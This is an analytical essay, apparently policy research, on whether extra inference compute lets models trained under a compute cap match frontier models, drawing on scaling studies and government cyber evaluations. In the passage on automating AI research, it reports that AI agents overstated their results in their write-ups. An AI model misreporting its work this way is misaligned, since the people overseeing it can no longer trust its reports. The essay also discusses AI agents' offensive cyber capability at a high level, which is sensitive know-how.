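Ruiloba Portilla estimated the rate by comparing how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The post doesn't explain the discrepancy, so both factors are worth considering, but 14 deserves more weight. On the long-context benchmark, a tenfold increase in training compute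 had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in tokens.

These token counts cover a whole run of the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so if each model saw each question once, the better-trained models used about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,100. The first figure is close to answering directly, and the second is a moderate amount of reasoning. Some of the measured trade-off between training and inference may therefore come from post-training for reasoning, which the better-trained models may have lacked. Each curve also combines results from different models, so it doesn't show what the owner of one model would gain by running it longer.

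A comparison of two OpenAI models from the same release avoids most of these problems. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, and each can run at several levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every level. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which has an agent deal with simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally made better use of extra tokens on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that on easier ones the smaller model can do well without much further scaling. Each of these gains was estimated from only two settings, low and high effort, so the 5.15 figure is rough.

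The public results are also sparse once split by training compute, tokens and date, and most come from science, mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so it has to be estimated, and errors in the estimates directly affect the rate. The study covers only single runs of each benchmark. A state that made thousands of attempts and had a good verifier could get past the plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found, and the rate would then depend on the gains from repeated attempts.

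### From tokens to computation

A state pays for chips and electricity, and a small model uses less of both per token than a large one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that developers get the most from a larger training compute budget by increasing parameters and training tokens at nearly equal rates. Training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, so each grows with roughly the square root of the budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute therefore has about 3.2 times fewer parameters and uses about 3.2 times fewer FLOP per token.

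Dividing by 3.2 converts the rate of 14 to 25 in tokens to about 4.5 to 8 in FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla describes the token rate as in line with Villalobos and Atkinson's, but theirs is measured in compute. In compute, the new rate is more favourable to inference than theirs.

The square-root rule probably overstates how much compute per token a smaller model saves, though. Developers now train models that are much smaller than the rule recommends, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that the ratio of actual to recommended size has been falling by about 42% a year. The two gpt-oss models differ ninefold in training compute, so the rule predicts a threefold difference in active parameters, and therefore in compute per token. The actual parameter counts are 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion, a factor of only 1.4.

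A parameter count also leaves out the work of attending to earlier text. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the work of repeatedly reading the stored record of that text from a chip's memory. It estimates that once an answer passes about 4,000 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times the resources of the calculations with the parameters. The stored record grows slowly with model size. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases it by only 18%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes to store 32,000 tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model needs 8.

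This changes which model is the better choice. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models and found that some with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models of 30 billion or more by reasoning for longer, while using less compute in total. They counted the arithmetic of attention but not the memory traffic. Sadhukhan and colleagues counted both and found that, in the Qwen3 family, switching to a larger model was usually better than letting one below about 14 billion parameters reason for longer. In a second family the threshold was 7 billion. They also showed that sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only part of the earlier text, avoids much of this arithmetic and memory traffic, so a state could recover some of the small models' advantage through better software.

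### Across the cap

Grok 4 used 500 times as much training compute as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows, a gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude. If every order of magnitude required the same increase in tokens as the one Ruiloba Portilla measured, a capped model would need between 14.4^2.7 and 25^2.7 times as many tokens, or about 1,300 to 6,000 times. The simple rule divides this by the square root of 500, about 22, which gives very roughly 60 to 270 times the FLOP. The table shows how much the answer depends on the conversion.

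| What the state pays for | Rate per tenfold cut in training | Factor for a 500-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14–25 | 1,300–6,000 |
| FLOP, if parameters follow the square-root rule | 4.5–8 | 60–270 |
| FLOP, if active parameters differ as little as in the gpt-oss pair | 10–17 | 500–2,200 |
| Chip time, if it depends mainly on stored text as in Qwen3 | 11–19 | 630–2,900 |

The last row assumes that the extra tokens are split across separate attempts of ordinary length. In a single long chain, the compute used for attention would grow with the square of the length, so the factor would be much higher.

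In Ord's example, 10,000 times more inference makes up for a 1,000-fold cut in training. If the example refers to tokens, it fits these figures, which give 3,000 to 16,000 times more. If it refers to FLOP, it looks pessimistic, because the square-root rule gives about 90 to 500 times more.

Some frontier models of 2026 may have taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Closing a 100-fold gap in training compute would take about 200 to 630 times as many inference tokens, or 20 to 60 times the inference FLOP by the square-root rule. A country with large clusters could supply that much inference for many tasks, if the rates held.

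There are good reasons to doubt that they would. The calculation takes an exchange rate measured over one order of magnitude and applies it to almost three. It also depends on a score of 70%, which models with 10²⁴ FLOP can reach. The best models now score far higher on GPQA-Diamond, and capped models might never reach that level, however much inference they use. Prucs and colleagues found the same limit when measuring inference in FLOP. On easy mathematics, accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. It levelled off later on harder benchmarks, but extra computation still couldn't help a model solve problems that were too complex for it. Nearly all the models used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

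The method would also have to change, because a frontier answer of 10,000 tokens would become one of 13 to 60 million, far longer than any single chain of reasoning in these data. The state would have to spread the work over many attempts or agents and choose among the results. Where answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson's figures for repeated attempts imply a rate of 100, so a 500-fold gap would take 250,000 times the inference. Where answers are hard to check, they put the limit for repeated attempts at one order of magnitude of training. A 500-fold saving is also close to the top of the two to three orders of magnitude that they thought a combination of techniques could achieve. The range of 60 to 270 is therefore best read as the multiple of inference needed if the tradeoff does not worsen across the gap.

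### Why the rate worsens on harder tasks

An early experiment showed that no single exchange rate between inference and training holds for every problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, on mathematics questions sorted by difficulty. The large model answered each question once. The small model was given the same total compute, including training, and used the compute it saved by being smaller to revise its answers or search among them. If the developer expected light use, the small model could use roughly 260 times as much inference per question as it needed for a single answer. If the developer expected to generate 22 times as many tokens as the model had seen in training, it could use only about 16 times as much.

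With light use, the small model usually did better on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest ones, training the larger model was often more effective. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one, and that all their methods gained little on hard problems. A capped state would have no larger model to use for those questions.

Halder and Pehlevan derive a similar pattern mathematically. In their simplified model, a system learns a linear rule from noisy examples, produces k answers to a new question and submits the one that a judge scores highest. With a perfect judge and many attempts, the error is proportional to 1/k², so doubling the attempts cuts it to a quarter. When the examples are clear and plentiful, extra attempts reduce the error more than any amount of extra training data could. When noisier examples make the task harder,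 the proportional return on extra attempts stays the same but the return on extra training data rises, so the advantage of inference shrinks. They test other predictions on real language models but leave this trade-off for future work.

Training may also determine how fast a model improves with further attempts. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses another linear model, in which more training makes the error fall more steeply with repeated attempts, up to a point. The best division of a fixed budget therefore shifts towards training until the steepness stops increasing. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−0.5) for a well-trained model and as k^(−0.25) for a capped one. To halve its failures, the well-trained model needs 4 times as many attempts and the capped one needs 16 times as many. Every further halving widens the gap, so the exchange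 rate keeps rising as the target gets higher. The SciCode result for the gpt-oss models is consistent with this, though it comes from longer reasoning rather than repeated attempts.

### Designing a model under the cap

A state that trains a new model under the cap can at least design it for heavy use. A common rule, based on Hoffmann and colleagues' results, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives a model with about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion training tokens. The rule is meant to produce the best model for a given amount of training, and doesn't account for the compute needed to run it.

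Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what changes if the developer plans to make many attempts at each problem. One of their two methods extends the usual formula for a model's error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is the error that remains no matter how large the model is, and the next two terms shrink as the number of parameters N and training tokens D increase. The last term shrinks as the number of attempts k increases. With a fixed inference budget C, the developer can make k = C/(2N) attempts, so halving the model's size doubles the attempts. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to 106 small models.

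Both methods favoured models much smaller than the usual rule recommends, trained on far more text, an approach developers call overtraining. The researchers then trained 21 such models to check the forecast. With equal budgets for training and inference, the best overtrained model beat the best model built by the usual rule on all eight tests. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the missing last word of a passage, the budget allowed a model with 37 million parameters about 27 attempts per passage and a model with 455 million about two. The small model got at least one attempt right for 49.9% of the passages, compared with 27.3% for the large one. The small model had been trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter. The advantage of overtraining survived further training on particular tasks, although it narrowed on some of them.

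Under a 10²⁴ cap, a designer who followed this advice might choose 10 billion parameters and train them on about 17 trillion tokens. Each attempt would take about a ninth of the FLOP that the 90-billion model needs. But all the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tests counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A state has to identify the right attempt, and weaker models need better verifiers. Roberts and colleagues also left out the cost of attention, and that cost is why Sadhukhan and colleagues advise against very small models.

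As the inference budget C grows, the last term in the formula approaches zero and the best design moves back towards the usual rule, although Roberts and colleagues found their recommendations fairly stable across the budgets they tried. A government with idle chips and a strict cap is mainly short of training compute, so it has less reason to accept a weaker model to save compute on each attempt. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by de Vries that a model can't usefully shrink below about 30% of the recommended size, which would be about 27 billion parameters here. Ruiloba Portilla also cites a study that found that models below a critical size never learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data. For a state that wants frontier-level results on hard problems, a moderately overtrained model looks safer than an extremely small one.

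### Diminishing returns to training

The gap that inference has to close may also matter less than the raw numbers suggest. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built on small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones, because each further increase in training compute buys less. They use a formula for pretraining loss (lower is better) in terms of training compute C:

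L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a loss about 0.20 above that floor, and one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a loss about 0.08 above it. The 500-fold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 0.13. Another 500-fold increase would lower it by only 0.05 more.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who spends $1,000 on every model while the leading companies increase their spending 3.6-fold each year. The leaders pull ahead at first, but chips get cheaper and algorithms improve for everyone. Eventually these shared gains matter more than the leaders' extra spending, so the gap peaks and then closes. Gundlach and colleagues extend the argument to inference by simplifying Villalobos and Atkinson's rule. They assume that doubling either training or inference compute makes up for halving the other, which gives extra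 inference the same diminishing returns as extra training.

A training cap would weaken the mechanism behind this convergence. The small developer in Gundlach and colleagues' model catches up because $1,000 buys more FLOP every year and each FLOP achieves more. A cap written in FLOP cancels the first gain, and the MIRI draft would restrict the research that produces the second. If both gains stopped while a rival outside the agreement kept scaling, the capped model's loss would stay 0.20 above the floor, and the gap would slowly widen towards 0.20 as the rival approached the floor. If algorithms kept improving at the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume, and the frontier's raw compute stayed constant, the gap in loss would shrink by about 15% a year.

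Small differences in loss can also mean large differences in ability. A model that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 36% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 12%. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may fail in contests, where an opponent looks for situations a weaker system handles badly. They are also unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain. Their evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best cheap models had nearly caught up with the best models overall. But when the researchers instead compared models by parameter count, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing.

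## On what work do weaker models with larger budgets catch up with stronger ones?

A state that stops training while a rival continues soon has the older model, and its obvious response is to let that model use more tokens. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published several studies testing older and newer models at a range of token budgets. In cybersecurity tests, a weaker model with a large budget can outperform a stronger one with a small budget. The weaker model usually falls behind again when both have large budgets, and it could not complete some tasks at any budget AISI tried.

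Newer models also tend to have better algorithms and post-training, so the gap between two generations doesn't reflect training compute alone. It is still a reasonable estimate of the gap a state would face if it kept its existing models while others developed newer ones.

### Software, mathematics and medicine

The broadest of the studies comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Its main experiment used six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers let each model use between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and counted everything the model read as well as everything it wrote. Besides Humanity's Last Exam, the tasks came from four benchmarks:

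- TerminalBench 2.0, in which an agent does technical jobs by typing commands
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors

All the models worked in the same simple harness. When a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model ran five times on every task under each condition.

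The table shows what the models gained when their budget rose from each benchmark's usual limit to the study's limit. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) | Success with one long run → ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% → 72% |
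| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% → 70% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% → 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% → 61% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% → 78% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look tiny because the usual limits are already high. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 AISI post that draws on the same research, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On TerminalBench, most of that improvement must come before 7.3 million tokens. A state that now gives its software agents a million tokens each could therefore gain a good deal from giving them several million, but much less from extending a single run far beyond that.

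McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the highest budget. They treated a curve as nearly flat if, at the rate seen there, ten times more tokens would add less than one percentage point. On HealthBench, all six models had flattened out within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, none had flattened out even at 10 million. In mathematics, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. This counts against using more tokens to make up for an older model, but the evidence is thin because the mathematics test had only twelve problems and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

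Most of these runs ended with tokens left because the model kept giving the same answer. The harness stopped a run after three equivalent submissions in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, so if the token limit were raised on such work, most of the extra tokens would go unused. On TerminalBench, however, about a third of the runs used the whole budget.

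Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were correct and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The difference was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. This kind of feedback is realistic for software, where a team can run tests, but much less so for hard academic questions, because anyone who could tell the model its answer was wrong would probably already know the right one.

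The scores without feedback are also inflated, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission in the run was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, success fell on most of the benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it, so the software results are closer to what a user would receive.

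The ten shorter runs helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, apparently because it made better use of a single long run. Splitting tokens among separate runs therefore makes more sense for older models, as long as each run gets enough tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs beat one only when the total budget reached about 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million per run.

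These figures again measure coverage, so getting usable results also takes a good verifier. In the HealthBench comparison, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median for all runs, and a model had ten chances to produce one. A doctor would still have to work out which of the ten answers was the good one.

### Cybersecurity

AISI's most extensive evidence is on computer security, where an agent can quickly find out whether an approach has worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports tests of agents with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November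 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size for such tests, while older models gained less.

Because each doubling of the token budget brings an equal gain, every further improvement takes far more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. At the same rate, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The first step is cheap, with attempts at the 50-million-token limit costing around $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

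McFadyen and colleagues included 71 of AISI's cyber tasks and results from ten models dating from April 2025 to April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI adds in its July post that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

A larger limit can also waste money on attempts that have already failed. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as agents use more tokens after a fatal mistake or on a problem they can't solve. Beyond the budget where the cost per success is lowest, a state would do better to start a new attempt than to prolong an old one.

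Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to succeed. Token use rose roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. By AISI's rough figures, an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. Because these figures reflect whichever agent succeeded with the fewest tokens, a state with a weaker model should expect to use more.

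### Older models with more tokens against newer ones with fewer

In one case in AISI's July post, extra tokens helped more than a better model did. The post estimates an 80% time horizon for each model, which is the length of cyber task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. The table compares one recent model, which AISI does not name, with AISI's estimate for the current frontier.

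| Tokens per task | One recent model | Current frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 40 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 50 million | about 4 hours | about 14 hours |

With twenty times the tokens, the weaker model could handle tasks twice as long as the frontier model could with the smaller budget. If the weaker model's horizon grew at a steady proportional rate between the two budgets, it would have matched the frontier model at about 16 million tokens, roughly six times what the frontier model used.

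The weaker model falls behind again if the stronger model's owner also spends more. With 50 million tokens each, the frontier model's horizon was 3.5 times as long as the weaker model's, compared with 3 times at the smaller budget. The weaker model would need around 400 million tokens to reach 14 hours, if its steady growth continued that far. AISI found the same widening across the past year's models. It estimated that the frontier was improving about 60% faster when models had 50 million tokens per task than when they had 2.5 million.

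METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a second case of an older model catching up, this time with people using the models. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The older model could therefore substitute for the newer one if people worked about 1.8 times as long. The task suited this substitution because participants could time the script after every change.

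Over a longer period, the 18 months between two model releases, extra tokens fell far short of closing the gap. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a simulated company network, later named The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Increasing the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved results by up to 59%.

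If GPT-4o had gained the full 59% from the tenfold larger token budget, it would have completed 2.7 steps, still far fewer than the 9.8 that Opus 4.6 completed with the original budget. AISI found that each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. At one step per increase, GPT-4o would need eight increases, or 100 million times the original budget, to catch up. No state could supply that for ordinary work, and there is little reason to think the trend would continue that far. The same percentage gain would have taken Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps, so its lead in steps would have grown if both models had received the larger budget.

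Later tests on the same network show that finishing the attack required both a strong model and a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped improving before it reached 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the necessary ability. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026 was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI raised its estimate of the time a human expert would need from 14 hours in the earlier study to about 20 in July.

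McFadyen and colleagues offer an explanation for why some gaps close and others don't. They split the improvement between generations into three parts:

- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five runs
- reliability, how often it solves the tasks within its reach
- efficiency, how many tokens it uses to solve them

A model that is only less efficient can catch up by using more tokens, and one that is less reliable can catch up through repeated attempts if someone can recognise the successful ones. Neither helps with tasks beyond the model's reach, meaning those it never solves. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five, but they used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Most of the progress was therefore of the kinds that are harder to replace with inference.

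AISI also notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A state could therefore benefit from keeping several old models and trying each of them, again provided it could tell which had succeeded.

### Open-weight models

A country without an advanced AI laboratory would probably start from an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Across all its tests, AISI puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most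 of 2025.

AISI also ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, twenty times the earlier budget. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. This evidence suggests that a state would not have moved up the ranking by increasing its spending if its rivals had done the same.

On The Last Ones, AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. More attempts might solve the first problem if a model sometimes gets past the difficult step, but the second might require a better harness.

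The open-weight models were much cheaper to run, according to AISI's estimates from the developers' advertised prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| A run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A task that both models solved every time | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
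| A task that both models solved every time | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

One Opus run costs about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. On a short task that DeepSeek V4-Pro solves 5% of the time, 71 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success, making them a strong substitute for a better model. On the simulated network, 71 attempts would help much less if most of them stopped at the same step. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, because they reflect each company's pricing decisions and because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose charges may differ.

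Other measurements put the open-weight models slightly further behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best of them scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI warned that the GLM-5.2 result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave some reason for that caution. It found Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models.

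### Harnesses and specialised systems

When we compare token budgets, we assume that more computation per answer costs more and that everything else stays the same. Results on the ARC puzzles show that both assumptions can fail badly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. In it, an agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's score and total cost at several levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses.

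| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At higher effort, the model used fewer tokens over the whole test because it found solutions in fewer moves, and each move required another call to the model. A weaker model that needs many more moves could use few tokens per move but many per game. A state therefore can't assume that saving tokens at each step of a long job will save computation overall.

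The harness made a larger difference than the effort level. In the standard harness, the model kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long conversations. At maximum effort, switching to it raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The low score puzzled the company because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to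 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

A state with capable engineers could therefore gain more from better software than from more chips. But the gain is hard to keep exclusive, since a rival can use the same software with a stronger model. The better harness also didn't close the gap between generations in this case. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower with the good harness than GPT-6 Astra did with the poor one, though they were tested on different sets of games.

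Specialised systems complicate the comparison further because they can score highly with limited compute. ARC-AGI-2 uses fixed grid puzzles, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* challenged entrants to reach 85% within strict limits on computation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists contest entries as having $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. The 2025 winner scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the winning score came from the hidden part of the test.

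The winning systems run offline and are open source, so any government could copy them. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt a system during the test. The winning team in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness, although the two may not have played the same games.

Small systems can evidently match much larger ones on a narrow task with clear answers. They did so through years of design work on one kind of puzzle, with 1,455 teams competing in 2025 alone. A government could organise a similar effort for a few problems it cares about, such as finding flaws in one widely used program, but it could hardly do so for every kind of work a general frontier model can do.

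### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

AISI thinks extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as they can in programming, security and mathematics. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the most extreme example. Each agent's share of the tokens was not far outside the range AISI budgets for a single run, though AISI's budgets also count the tokens a model reads. A state with a large serving cluster could run just as many agents, but on an older model. The behaviour of older models on FrontierMath suggests that these weaker agents might have run out of new ideas before finding the proof.

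In security tasks, too, the agent can usually tell from the result whether it has succeeded. AISI's short tasks end when the agent obtains a hidden piece of text, with no penalty for earlier failures. Its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-defended network, a failed attempt could expose the attacker, so repeated attempts would probably be worth less than these tests suggest. Defensive work may also gain less from extra compute, because an agent that searches records for signs of an intrusion gets no clear signal when it has found everything, though one that repairs a known flaw can at least test the repair.

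Being able to check an answer is not always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a new way of training a model and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper describing it, but their success could be measured by training a model with the new method and testing it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

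Testing each idea in this kind of research requires a slow, expensive training run, so an agent can't make thousands of attempts as it can with a short program. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. A state that relied on such reports to choose among many projects would often choose the wrong one. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

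In another test, by the Princeton evaluation project CRUX, agents did all the engineering needed to answer two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on those questions judged the resulting papers and rejected both. MINT Research calls the project's approach author-graded, meaning that people who know the problem well decide whether the work is good. These reviewers are demanding, and their time is scarce. A state that ran a thousand such projects would need a thousand expert reviews to find the ones that succeeded.

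Ordinary office work raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong repeated the exercise the following month with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

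Extra inference looks like a poor replacement for a better model on work that automated tests can't judge, such as designing a clear graphic or writing a research plan worth following. A state could ask its model for a hundred versions, but a person would have to compare them, and a model used as a judge would make its own errors. Longer runs also added almost nothing to HealthBench scores.

Frontier models' weakness on these tasks also limits what a capped state would lose. The state wants to match the best existing models, and where those models don't yet meet a professional standard, their owners still need people to finish the job. A state with an older model could do the same with more human labour, as METR's participants did with Opus 4.6. It would lose more if frontier models learned to do the whole job, because it would then have to replace them with people or with inference that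 it couldn't easily check.

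## When is it cheaper to pay per task than to train a bigger model?

Extra inference lets a weaker model match a stronger one on some kinds of work, but the model's owner pays for the extra computation on every task, whereas a developer pays to train a bigger model only once. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord likened this to the difference between a stock and a flow. Each use of a bigger model also costs somewhat more, because it usually has more parameters. But if inference has to replace a tenfold increase in pretraining, Ord reckons every use costs ten times as much. For a 10,000-fold increase, work that might have cost $1 an hour could cost $10,000 an hour.

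### The break-even volume

Inference is therefore the cheaper choice for someone with few tasks, and training for someone with many. The break-even volume is the number of tasks at which the two cost the same. Suppose the bigger model takes T₁ FLOP to train and c₁ FLOP per task, and the capped model takes T₀ to train and c₀ per task. The total for n tasks is T₁ + n·c₁ with the bigger model and T₀ + n·c₀ with the capped one. The totals are equal when

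n = (T₁ − T₀) / (c₀ − c₁),

which is the extra training cost divided by the extra cost per task.

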